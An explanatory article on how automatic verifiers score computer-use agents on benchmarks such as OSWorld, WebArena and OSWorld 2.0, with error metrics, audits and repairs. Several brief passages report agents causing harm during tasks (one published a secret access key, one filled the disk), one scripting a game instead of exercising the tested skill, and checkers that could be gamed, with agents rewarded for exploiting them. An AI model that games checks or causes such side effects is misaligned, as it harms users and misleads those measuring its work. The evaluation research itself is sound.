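# How reliably automatic verifiers judge computer-use agents, in evaluation and in training

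## Tasks, trajectories and verdicts

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks by operating a graphical interface, sometimes with a command line as well. It receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes in web pages, desktop programs or phone apps. People can judge whether it did what the user asked by reviewing a recording of the attempt, but this is slow. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) required roughly 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 recordings. Developers therefore leave most of these judgements to a verifier, an automatic procedure that returns PASS or FAIL. They use its verdicts to score agents on benchmarks and to train later agents, so its mistakes affect both.

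### From instruction to verdict

Xie, Zhang and colleagues presented OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, in *OSWORLD* (2024). Promptfoo, a software vendor, uses one of these tasks as the example in its guide *Evaluate OSWorld with Inspect*. The agent must total the Revenue and Total Expenses columns of a workbook named NetIncome.xlsx and put the totals on a new sheet.

OSWorld builds the starting state before the agent acts. It launches a virtual machine (a simulated computer that it can reset), copies in the workbook and opens it in LibreOffice Calc, a spreadsheet program. The agent then gets a screenshot, returns an action such as a click at certain coordinates, and gets the next screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares DONE, declares FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or runs out of steps. The median OSWorld task takes six steps, according to the research group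 Epoch AI, though a rare long one, in which the agent marks multiple-choice exams, takes 104.

The trajectory is the ordered record of screenshots, actions and any written reasoning. The final state is what the agent leaves behind in the machine (files, settings, running programs). Xie and colleagues distinguish the two by formally defining a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action changes the computer's state and a screenshot shows only part of that state.

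OSWorld begins its check by running post-processing commands that may save files or reopen applications. A sample command in its documentation presses Ctrl+S. Where the commands include this, an agent that typed the right totals into a spreadsheet but never saved them can still pass. For a spreadsheet task, a "getter" function then copies the final workbook out of the virtual machine, and a "metric" function compares it with what the task's author expected and returns a number between 0 and 1. The agent's own report doesn't affect the score, except on a set of 30 deliberately infeasible tasks, where declaring FAIL is the correct answer. As Promptfoo points out, an agent can answer DONE and score 0 if the sheet is wrong.

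### Wish, state and evidence

In the NetIncome task, the user wants two correct totals on a new sheet, saved in the file, and presumably no other changes to the workbook. The verifier judges the final workbook indirectly, using a written description of what the user wants and limited evidence, perhaps a copy of one file or perhaps the last five screenshots. Its verdict can be wrong if the description doesn't match what the user wants or the evidence doesn't accurately show the workbook's final state.

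Evidence and state differ when the screen shows the totals but the file on disk is still the old one. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discusses nearly the same case, in which a screenshot of edited text can support a claim about what is visible, but only reading the file can show that the edit reached the disk. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the visible part the surface state and the rest the latent state, and adds that even human evaluators struggle on some tasks when they see only the surface state. A comparison in *OpenComputer* (2026) suggests that the gap is not small. On 120 tasks, using the same checklist, a hard-coded verifier that read the application's state agreed with human annotators 113 times, while a model that judged the trajectory agreed 95 times.

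A verifier with full access to the state can still misjudge an agent if its criteria are narrower than what the user wanted. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts about books, but got a FAIL from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. Criteria can also be too generous. Xie and colleagues concede that OSWorld's evaluation functions mainly check the requested result and do little to detect damage elsewhere, so an agent could presumably write the right totals, delete a neighbouring file, and pass. Some tasks are impossible in the environment. Dong and colleagues found one that asks for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that exposes no battery, so a FAIL is misleading about the agent even though it correctly reports that the task wasn't completed.

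People also interpret some requests differently. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. By that standard, a user who asked for a table through one booking site will usually accept the same table through another. The annotators of *OSReward* were stricter on a different point. They failed any answer that the agent did not obtain or check through the environment, even if it was correct. Two studies can therefore assign different "true" labels to the same attempt, in which case no verifier can match both.

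Rosset and colleagues also separate two questions that a single verdict tends to mix. An outcome verdict settles whether the user's goal was achieved, yes or no. A process score grades how well the agent acted given what it could control. They compute it from a rubric, a list of separately scored requirements derived from the task:

process score = points earned ÷ points available, over the requirements that apply

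Suppose an agent finds the right product but then reaches a login page and has no password. If it reports the obstacle, it earns full process credit but still fails on outcome, because the user has nothing in the cart. Benchmark scores can differ widely depending on which of the two is used. On 599 attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent, the same verifier passed 39.6% on process and 23.2% on outcome. From here on, "verdict" alone means the outcome verdict.

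### Kinds of verifier and uses of a verdict

Verifiers differ in who writes the test and what evidence it can use. A programmatic checker is code that reads files, databases, pages or settings and compares them with an expected result. People wrote the checkers in OSWorld. A generated checker is similar code written by a language model. A model judge is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. It reads the trajectory and gives a verdict. An environment-probing verifier also uses a model, but it gathers new evidence from the live environment after the attempt ends, for instance by opening the saved workbook.

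The verdicts have three uses. A benchmark averages them into a score. A data filter keeps only the attempts that passed, as examples for later training. Reinforcement learning uses the verdicts as rewards.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and feedback. The agent is called the policy: given the instruction and the screenshots so far, it assigns probabilities to possible next actions. Each attempt receives a reward, commonly 1 for PASS and 0 for FAIL, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make actions from well-rewarded attempts more probable. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, compares the rewards from a group of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's "advantage". If two of eight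 attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. When all eight attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward signal.

### Measuring a verifier's errors

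Researchers measure a verifier by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts they treat as true. These labels usually come from people and sometimes from another checker. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and truly succeeds in 60 of them.

| | Verifier returns PASS | Verifier returns FAIL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly successful | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Truly failed | 8 | 32 | 40 |
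| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly failed attempts that the verifier passes, here 8 of 40, or 20%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly successful attempts that it fails, here 6 of 60, or 10%. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is one minus the FNR, here 90%. Each rate is calculated within a row of the table, and the rows group attempts by what really happened.

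Other measures are calculated by column, as shares of all PASS or all FAIL verdicts. Precision is the share of PASS verdicts that are correct, 54 of 62 or 87.1%. Its complement is the wrong-pass share, 8 of 62 or 12.9%. The wrong-fail share is the share of FAIL verdicts that are incorrect, 6 of 38 or 15.8%. If training data is filtered by keeping only trajectories with a PASS verdict, the wrong-pass share is the fraction of the kept set that actually failed, whatever the FPR.

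Several metrics combine both kinds of mistake into a single number. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 86% here, but it can be high even for a useless verifier. If 70% of attempts fail, a verifier that always returns FAIL is 70% accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the TPR with the share of failed attempts that the verifier catches, which here gives (90% + 80%) ÷ 2 = 85%. The verifier that always returns FAIL gets 50%. Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR, gives the same information on a scale where a perfect verifier scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0. Here it is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. F1, which many papers report, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.89.

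Cohen's kappa asks how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would give. The verifier returns PASS 62% of the time and the reference labels are positive 60% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would agree on a success in 0.62 × 0.60 = 37.2% of cases and on a failure in 0.38 × 0.40 = 15.2%, together 52.4%. Actual agreement is 86%, and kappa is the achieved part of the possible improvement:

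kappa = (0.86 − 0.524) ÷ (1 − 0.524) = 0.71

Kappa can also measure agreement between two people. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, two annotators disagreed about the outcome of roughly a fifth of 106 attempts, for a kappa of 0.57. A verifier with a similar kappa against human labels agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another.

If a weaker agent actually succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, the same verifier, still with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, passes 9 of the 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures.

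| Measure | Agent with 60 successes | Agent with 10 successes |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 20% | 20% |
| FNR | 10% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 81% |
| Precision | 87.1% | 33.3% |
| Wrong-pass share | 12.9% | 66.7% |
| Wrong-fail share | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Two thirds of the weaker agent's passes are wrong, although nothing about the verifier has changed. The reason is that a weak agent supplies many failures for the verifier to pass by mistake and few successes to dilute them. If s is the agent's true success rate,

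precision = s × TPR ÷ (s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR)

and the second term of the denominator takes over as s falls. Neither success rate is far-fetched. The best agent in the 2024 tests of Xie and colleagues scored 12.24% on OSWorld, and Cui and colleagues measured 55.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a revised version in early 2026. A precision figure from one agent therefore says little about the next.

The table assumes a fixed FPR, but a real verifier's FPR can vary between agents. Rosset and colleagues applied the native verifiers of three web benchmarks to two agents, using their own verifier's outcome verdicts as reference labels. All three verifiers had a higher FPR for GPT-5 than for the weaker Fara-7B: 0.72 against 0.60, 0.49 against 0.23, and 0.49 against 0.25. One plausible explanation is that a capable agent's failures look more like successes. The row measures depend on the kinds of failures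 an agent produces, even though they do not automatically change with its success rate.

Papers also use these terms loosely. In an appendix, Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 attempts that the human annotators of an earlier dataset had marked successful, judged 8 to be failures, and reported an "FPR" of about 0.27. The denominator is 30 passes, so the figure is a wrong-pass share. Dong and colleagues audited 150 attempts with FAIL verdicts and reported 10.7% "evaluator false negatives", which is a wrong-fail share. An FNR can't be calculated from their sample because it contains no PASS verdicts. In the weaker agent's column, a wrong-fail share of 1.4% accompanies an FNR of 10%. *OSReward* uses "success recall" for the TPR and "fail recall" for one minus the FPR.

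Even a correctly computed FPR depends on the reference label. In its tests on live environments, *VeriCUA* treats each benchmark's official checker as correct, so when the checker wrongly fails an attempt and the verifier rightly passes it, the pass counts as a false positive. *VeriCUA* also lets its verifier abstain and counts abstentions as FAIL, which can only lower the FPR and raise the FNR compared with making the verifier choose PASS or FAIL.

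## Checkers written by people: how they decide and where they fail

The official checkers that *VeriCUA* treated as correct are programs that people wrote task by task. Such a program returns the same score whenever it gets the same final state, and it costs little to run. In *Who Grades the Graders?* (2026), Shi, Sharma and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, add that an agent can't change the program's verdict by arguing. But a checker catches only the faults its author thought to test for, and accepts only the kinds of success its author foresaw.

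### One OSWorld task from setup to score

OSWorld keeps each task in a configuration file that holds the instruction, the starting state and the check. In one task, the agent must create a sheet named Sheet2 in the workbook DemographicProfile.xlsx, merge its cells A1 to C1, write "Demographic Profile" there in bold white text on blue, and add three pivot tables (summaries that group a table's rows) with the percentages for sex, civil status and highest educational attainment.

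1. OSWorld reverts the virtual machine to a snapshot, a stored copy of the whole computer's state. It then downloads the workbook into the user's home folder and opens it. Xie and colleagues combined a general snapshot with separate commands for each task because a full snapshot per task would have taken gigabytes each time.
2. The agent works until it stops or runs out of steps.
3. Post-processing brings the workbook's window to the front, waits half a second, presses Ctrl+S and waits again.
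4. One getter copies DemographicProfile.xlsx out of the virtual machine. Another downloads a reference workbook in which the task's author has already done the work.
5. The metric, a function named compare_table, applies two rules. One compares the pivot tables on Sheet2 with those in the reference workbook, by their row fields, column fields, data fields and filters. The other inspects cell A1 and requires the exact text, a blue fill, bold type and white letters.
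6. The attempt scores 1 if both rules hold and 0 otherwise.

Neither rule covers the merged cells. An agent that formatted A1 correctly but left it unmerged would presumably pass.

Getters often have to do more than copy a file. In one task, the agent must set the number of undo steps to 100 in GIMP, an image editor. Post-processing quits GIMP, presumably so that it writes its settings to disk, and the getter then fetches the settings file. For VS Code, a code editor, Xie and colleagues wrote an extension that reports the editor's internal settings. The mail program Thunderbird encrypts its account details, so they used a decryption tool. When a task ends with an unsent email, the getter reads the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen's contents that operating systems provide for assistive software.

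A checker can also obtain the expected result when it runs. In an example from OSWorld's documentation, the user wants the open web page saved to the desktop as a PDF without margins. The checker makes its own PDF from the same web address and compares it with the agent's. Xie and colleagues similarly use a script to look up the current value of facts that change, such as a researcher's citation count.

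People who write checkers can allow for variety by listing several acceptable results joined with "or", or by choosing a lenient metric, such as one that ignores line breaks when comparing two Word documents. This takes a lot of work. Xie and colleagues spent about two hours per task writing and examining the check, and then two people who had not written the task attempted it. After four further rounds of repairs, they still expected more adversarial testing to reveal both false passes and false failures.

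### What other benchmarks inspect

Many of WebArena's 812 tasks ask for information, so its checker has to judge answers as well as actions. The *WebArena* paper (2023) defines three ways to compare an answer with a reference. Under exact_match, the two must be identical. Under must_include, the agent's answer only has to contain the reference. fuzzy_match uses a language model to judge whether the two mean the same, so "2h58min" can match "2:58". Part of WebArena's checker is therefore a model judge, but it only compares two short texts and isn't given the trajectory.

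Checkers need other evidence to judge actions. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which reuses WebArena's sites and protocol for more tedious chores, describes one check that compares the final URL with the expected one and another that extracts particular elements from a page after the agent finishes. According to *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), the validators may also query a site's database or API.

AndroidWorld is a benchmark of phone tasks. Cui and colleagues note that each task has its own hand-written test code. The tests inspect the state of the device and the apps' databases. If the task were to add a contact, a matching entry in the contacts database would be enough to pass, whichever buttons the agent had pressed. WorkArena covers office work in ServiceNow, a business platform, and its checkers look up the database records that the agent should have created or changed. Such records are more robust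 evidence than a page, because a redesign can move a button without changing the record.

These benchmarks also differ in how much checking code their tasks share. Xie and colleagues count 134 evaluation functions for OSWorld's 369 tasks, 5 for WebArena, and 7 for WorkArena, which generates some 23,000 task instances from 29 templates. A few shared functions are easier to test thoroughly, but a mistake in one recurs in every task that uses it. In OSWorld, a mistake more often affects only one or a few tasks, and someone has to check those tasks to find it.

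*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the 2024 benchmark, has 108 long tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Many run on imitations of real services (email, banking, expense claims) that the benchmark hosts itself. Each site stores its state as structured data, and the checker reads that data at the end, along with any files the agent uploaded. The agent is meant to reach the site only through the browser.

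### Correct work that fails

Most OSWorld checks ignore how an agent reached its result. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal, and can replace much of the intended clicking with scripts in another 30%. The checks are stricter about the result's form and location. In the PDF task, the getter fetches one exact file name from one folder. This is fair because the instruction asks for the desktop and the default name, but if the instruction were vaguer, the same check would wrongly fail an agent that put the file elsewhere. Shi and colleagues criticise OSWorld 2.0's task 018, in which the agent arranges a meeting by email and calendar, because an agent that schedules the meeting by a slightly different path can score zero, the same as one that never tried. They also count a small timing offset as a harmless variation, which is more debatable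 because people do miss meetings scheduled at the wrong time.

Differences in format cause similar problems. In an OSWorld 2.0 task that involves applying for a US visa document, Claude Opus 4.7 found that the financial certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000. It asked the simulated user for a new certificate, checked the corrected one and submitted the application. It still lost points, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to "an evaluator canonicalization issue". Canonicalization means converting equivalent values, such as two ways of writing a date, to one standard form before comparing them.

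Sometimes the checker's author and the agent read the instruction differently. One OSWorld task asks the agent to align the first textbox on each of three slides, to the right on slide 3, to the centre on slide 4 and to the left on slide 5. This can mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and "first" is also unclear because the boxes on two of the slides belong to groups. The checker accepts only aligned text in the topmost box of each group, so an agent can fail through an unlucky guess. The two reviewers at Epoch AI disagreed about whether the task was fatally ambiguous. In another task, the user asks for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", and the checker also requires noon as the time on both days. The instruction doesn't mention this requirement, so the agent may not realise that there is anything to guess.

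A check that worked when written can stop working later. For a task about finding the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor, the OSWorld checker locates parts of the page by their exact position in the page's structure. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, no agent can pass. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks rely on live internet data. Another eight tasks involve Google Drive and may break during setup, for instance when the machine's network address changes. Xie and colleagues allow evaluators to leave these eight out.

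A software update can also make a correct check wrong. Some of the 30 infeasible tasks are impossible because an application dropped a feature, so if a later version restored it, FAIL would be the wrong answer. Xie and colleagues tied their LibreOffice tasks to version 7.3.7.2. Each release of OSWorld 2.0 fixes the versions of the tasks, websites, code and machine images, and corrections require a new release. Fixing versions keeps later changes from breaking a correct check, but any mistake in a release remains until the next one.

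The answer key can be wrong from the start. One OSWorld task asks the agent to fill a table's empty cells with the average and then find the median price. The key gives 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. If Epoch AI is right, the checker fails an agent that calculates correctly and passes one that happens to repeat the task author's mistake.

### Failed work that passes

Wrong passes are probably harder to notice than wrong fails. A developer whose agent did the job but scored 0 has a reason to look into the checker, while nobody has much reason to complain when an agent fails and scores 1.

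When a checker wrongly passes an agent's work, it has usually tested some of the task's requirements but not all of them. In one OSWorld task, the user finds the cells of a spreadsheet too large to click and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit" from 260%. The checker tests only whether the zoom level has gone down, so, as Epoch AI points out, an agent could shrink the sheet to an unreadable 10% and pass. Yuan and colleagues describe a user who wants the shortest walking route. If the checker confirms only the points along the way, a driving route also passes.

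Text comparisons can lead to the same mistake. As defined, must_include passes an answer that names several candidates as long as the right one is among them. Shi and colleagues report that checks which search for keywords or numbers anywhere in a document can give full marks to an unstructured block of text, even when the task called for a table that ties each value to its label. They also found word-overlap scoring that rewarded deliverables for repeating the wording of the instruction. Stricter matching can reject correct answers. For example, exact_match would reject "2:58" where the key has "2h58min". Whoever writes a text comparison often has to choose between accepting some wrong answers and rejecting some correct ones.

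A checker that confirms the requested result can also miss damage elsewhere. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent pushed a software project to GitLab, a site for hosting code, as the user had asked, but it also published a secret access key stored in one of the project's files. In another, an agent with about 398 MB of free disk space downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. Yuan and colleagues wrote eight diagnostic checks for side effects such as leaked credentials, damaged documents and changed administrator rights. These checks run on a subset of tasks, and their findings are reported separately from the score, so an attempt can count as complete even if it did harm. Anyone who uses only the score, for example as a training reward, misses those findings.

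Including side effects in every score would be difficult. Normal computer use constantly changes logs, caches and temporary files, so the checker's author would have to specify in advance which changes are acceptable. A list of known dangers is more practical, but like any hand-written check, it covers only the dangers somebody listed.

Shi and colleagues also found that blank templates and unedited original files could score over 80% under weak checks. Many requirements for an edited document already hold before anyone edits it: the file exists, it opens, the columns have the right names, and the other pages are intact. If each of these earns points, an agent can score without doing anything. Checkers can avoid this by giving points only for what has to change and deducting points for unwanted changes elsewhere.

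Whether a pass is wrong may also depend on what the task is for. OSWorld 2.0 includes a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, meant to test whether an agent can react to a moving screen. GPT-5.5 reached the required score with a script that played the game for it. Yuan and colleagues classed the intended skill as untested in that attempt. The same result would satisfy a user who only wanted the score, and a check of the final state cannot distinguish that purpose from testing the skill.

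### One verdict or many points

OSWorld's metric functions can return fractions, but its successor's developers describe the original scheme as pass or fail, and they consider that too coarse for long tasks. An agent that does nothing gets the same zero as one that finishes nearly everything and skips a last step. OSWorld 2.0 therefore divides each task into checkpoints, 27.25 on average, and gives each a weight:

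partial score = weights of the checkpoints passed ÷ weights of all checkpoints

binary completion = 1 if the partial score is 1, otherwise 0

The checker tests every checkpoint against the final state, so the order of the agent's steps doesn't matter. Most checkpoints are code, but a model judge answers yes-or-no questions about matters such as whether an email suits its context. These questions contribute 11.53% of the total score, and never more than half the score of any one task.

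Yuan and colleagues tested the checks in three stages. First, a coding agent wrote unit tests, which are small programs that run the scoring rules on sample results. Next, two people independently completed each task and compared the rules with the instruction. Finally, several leading agents attempted each task, which exposed solutions the task's author had not expected. Disagreements at each stage led to revisions, and the team removed tasks that stayed ambiguous or infeasible.

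The paper reports both scores and treats binary completion as the main one. They give very different pictures of the same attempts:

| Agent | Binary completion | Mean partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |

The first three agents could take several actions per step and the other two only one, so the rows are not strictly comparable. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran under the same condition, however. Their partial scores are nearly equal, but Opus 4.7 completed five or six more tasks, so someone who wants finished work would prefer it.

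A partial score doesn't show whether the result is usable. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to file an expense claim for a conference trip. One attempt took 493 steps across five applications and scored 0.76. The agent submitted the claim, but with some discrepancies in the daily allowances and a few images missing from the attachments. An accounts department might well send that claim back. A single fatal error can also barely lower a weighted average. Shi and colleagues corrupted the most important number in each of 38 deliverables and scored them with checkers that a model had written. The checkers detected the error in only 13 cases, and in those the score fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%. They recommend "hard gates" for such facts, so that getting one wrong fails the whole deliverable, and points for everything else.

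All-or-nothing scoring hides how close an agent came, and it also magnifies small checker errors that fail correct work. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing correct work. A perfect attempt then passes all of them with probability 0.99²⁷, or about 76%, so the false negative rate is 24%. Under partial scoring with equal weights, the same flaw would lower a perfect attempt's score by only 1% on average. However, all-or-nothing scoring also makes wrong passes less likely, because an attempt with three separate defects gets a full score only if the checkpoints miss all three.

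This complicates one of the paper's main findings, that success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and none of the 17 that take longer than 163 minutes. Much of that decline must come from the agent, which loses track of details over hundreds of steps. But if the longer tasks also have more checkpoints, the checkers have more chances to fail the agent wrongly, and those errors could cause some of the decline.

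Tasks average 27 checkpoints, but a task can have hardly any. In task 010, the agent reads emails, picks out an approval letter from among decoys and compiles a checklist covering ten files. According to Shi and colleagues, the checker makes one comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. They object that a leading model scored 0 while two weaker models scored 1, but the leading model may have made a real mistake. Yuan and colleagues cite the same task as one that penalizes agents for not verifying their output. Still, a score of 0 doesn't show whether the leading model got one file wrong or all ten.

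## How often benchmark checkers are wrong, and what repairs changed

Faults like those in task 010 show that checkers make mistakes, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers audit the checkers by re-examining finished attempts or the checkers' code and counting the errors. One audit found no errors in 24 verdicts, while another found defects in a third of the tasks examined. Because the first counted wrong verdicts and the second counted defective tasks, each figure is hard to interpret without its denominator.

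### Failures on five benchmarks

Dong and colleagues ran no agents themselves, but started from 150 existing attempts that a benchmark had marked FAIL. They took 93 from AgentRewardBench, a public collection of web-agent trajectories. These covered WebArena, WorkArena, VisualWebArena (whose tasks depend on images) and AssistantBench (whose questions an agent must answer from the open web). The other 57 came from three agents' published runs on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld. To keep one agent or application from dominating, they shuffled the attempts within each group and drew from the groups in turn.

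They then sorted the FAILs into genuine failures, checker errors (the agent did the task but the checker rejected it), broken tasks (nobody could have passed them) and unclear cases. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, labelled all 150 attempts using the screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they agreed. The remaining 46 kept the label the models had agreed on.

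In total, 23 of the 150 FAIL verdicts were wrong, or 15.3%. Checker errors made up 10.7% of the sample and broken tasks 4.7%.

| Benchmark | FAILs reviewed | Checker errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong FAILs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
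| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The lack of errors in WorkArena's sample fits its design, since its checkers look up database records instead of matching text. But the sample has only 24 FAIL verdicts, and a checker whose FAIL verdicts were wrong 10% of the time would still show no errors in a sample that size about 8% of the time. For WebArena, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from roughly 10% to 42%. Dong and colleagues advise against treating the rates for single benchmarks as calibrated estimates.

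The interval for all 150 attempts is 10.4% to 22.0%. It accounts for sampling error but not for disagreement about the labels, which was considerable. On the 104 attempts that everyone labelled, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the FAILs wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other human group judged 20.2% wrong. Those 104 include every attempt on which the models had disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. Still, a single reviewer could have reported a rate well above or below the published one.

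An audit that relies on text logs can also miss almost half of the checker errors it would find with screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 errors instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10.

Every attempt in the sample had failed, so the audit couldn't find any wrong passes.

### A complete set of OSWorld runs

Cui and colleagues needed trustworthy labels to test their own verifier, so they checked both the passes and the failures recorded by the benchmark's scripts. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks that don't involve Google Drive. They read every attempt the scripts had passed and found none that should have failed. Two annotators, both researchers who work on computer-use agents, then read the attempts the scripts had failed. One found 37 wrong verdicts and the other found 35. They agreed on 34, which became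 the final count because the script's verdict stood wherever they disagreed.

The paper doesn't report the 34 wrong fail verdicts as a rate, but its other figures are enough to calculate one. The scripts passed 55.9% of the 361 attempts, or about 202, and failed about 159. Roughly 21% of the fail verdicts were therefore wrong. Correcting those 34 verdicts raises the agent's success rate from about 56% to about 65%.

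Some of the 34 cases seem clear. One task asks the agent to identify a photograph of Mount Hua and name the file after the mountain. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only "Mount Hua.jpg", "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Hua.jpg". Another of the paper's examples is easier to dispute. The agent was asked to add a column to a table in columns A and B. It put the new column in D, and the script checked only C. The instruction didn't name a column, but many users would object to the empty column.

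Cui and colleagues also ran a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the same tasks. The scripts passed about 81 of its attempts and failed about 280. The paper doesn't report how many of those FAIL verdicts were wrong, but it scores eight verifiers against both the scripts' labels and the corrected ones. Working backwards from those scores gives 21 to 30 wrong FAIL verdicts, depending on which verifier's scores are used. That is 8% to 11% of the agent's FAIL verdicts, about half the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same scripts. A weak agent completes fewer tasks correctly, so the scripts have fewer correct attempts to reject, and its many real failures make the wrong verdicts a smaller share of the total.

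At Epoch AI, one reviewer inspected all 361 tasks and a second gave an opinion on a random sample. From how often the two agreed, Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of the tasks have errors serious enough to make them invalid. The reviewers found wrong answer keys, checks that are too strict or too lax, and ambiguous instructions. One task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that they couldn't identify. In another, a user complains that Chrome always opens funbrain.com and asks "What should I do?" That question calls for advice, but the task requires the agent to change the settings.

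Ten percent of 361 is about 36 tasks, close to the 34 wrong verdicts that Cui and colleagues found, but the match is probably a coincidence. A flawed task doesn't produce a wrong verdict if the agent happens to do what the checker was written to look for, and a lax check can't fail a correct solution. A checker that looks sound on inspection may also reject a correct solution that only one agent finds.

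### The search for wrong passes

Cui and colleagues' result is good news for OSWorld-Verified as a benchmark. If more than about 1.5% of the scripts' passes had been wrong, a reading of 202 passes would probably have turned up at least one. But the checks may still be easy to fool. For example, the check for the zoom task that Epoch AI criticised would pass an agent that shrank the sheet to 10%, but agents typically zoom out by a sensible amount, so the pass is correct.

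WebArena's checkers do less well. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a July 2025 checklist study, found that WebArena overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. It attributes this to substring matching, as in must_include, and an unvalidated model judge. Dong and colleagues found five wrong fails in 23, so WebArena's errors run in both directions. These errors partly cancel out in an average score, but each one still gives an individual attempt the wrong result.

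Researchers can also look for wrong passes by constructing them. *Veritas* (2026) did this for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work in which agents use real software through graphical interfaces and terminals. A language model read each checker's source code and wrote submissions to test it, and a second model tried to refute every suspected fault. Running the submissions confirmed that the checkers for 27 tasks (33%) accepted wrong work or rejected correct work.

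Of the 158 suspected faults that remained after the second model's review, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 made one too strict. One lenient checker was supposed to confirm that a script performed a survival analysis, but it only searched the script for five text patterns, all of which could appear in a single line of code that never runs. Another scored a search for relevant genes without penalizing false discoveries. One of the overly strict checkers gave zero for using the standard syntax for submitting jobs to a computing cluster.

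Lenient faults outnumbered strict ones by three to one in *Veritas*, while Cui and colleagues found 34 wrong fails and no wrong passes. Apart from the different benchmarks, the obvious explanation is that *Veritas* counted faults that somebody could exploit, whether or not any agent had. Such faults matter less for a benchmark score than what agents actually submit, but they matter a great deal for training, because an agent rewarded for exploiting them may learn to keep doing it.

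### Repairing OSWorld

The checklist study found that by July 2025, 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. It put the resulting loss for UI-TARS, then a leading open agent, at 28 percentage points across the Chrome tasks. That may be an upper limit, since 13 is 28% of 46 and UI-TARS would lose that much only if it could otherwise have completed all 13 tasks.

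The same month, XLANG Lab, the research group that built OSWorld, announced its repairs to the benchmark in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The group had spent more than 400 hours checking tasks before the first release, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI had still reported about 300 problems. Around ten people worked for roughly two months to fix them. When a task was faulty, they usually changed only its checker, so that new scores would stay comparable with old ones.

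For web tasks, they replaced some checks of a page's structure with checks of its URL, which changes less often. They swapped some sites that block automated visitors for similar ones and marked the tasks most likely to break again. They also moved booking dates, because a reservation task stops working once its date has passed.

Many of the other changes made checks more tolerant. If the user wants two CSV files joined and doesn't say what to do with the second header row, the checker now accepts any valid way of handling it. Spreadsheet checks ignore a dollar sign that doesn't affect the value, and image checks allow small differences in colour. Some tasks marked as infeasible turned out to be possible. For example, the team had assumed nobody could set a particular background in VS Code, until agents did it by installing an extension.

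Some faults were in the task setup. One task asks for a screenshot "where my cursor is located". The setup script put the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times, which worked only if LibreOffice had finished loading. If it hadn't, the agent started from the wrong position, and even a correct checker would reject sensible work. The team made such steps wait for the application to load.

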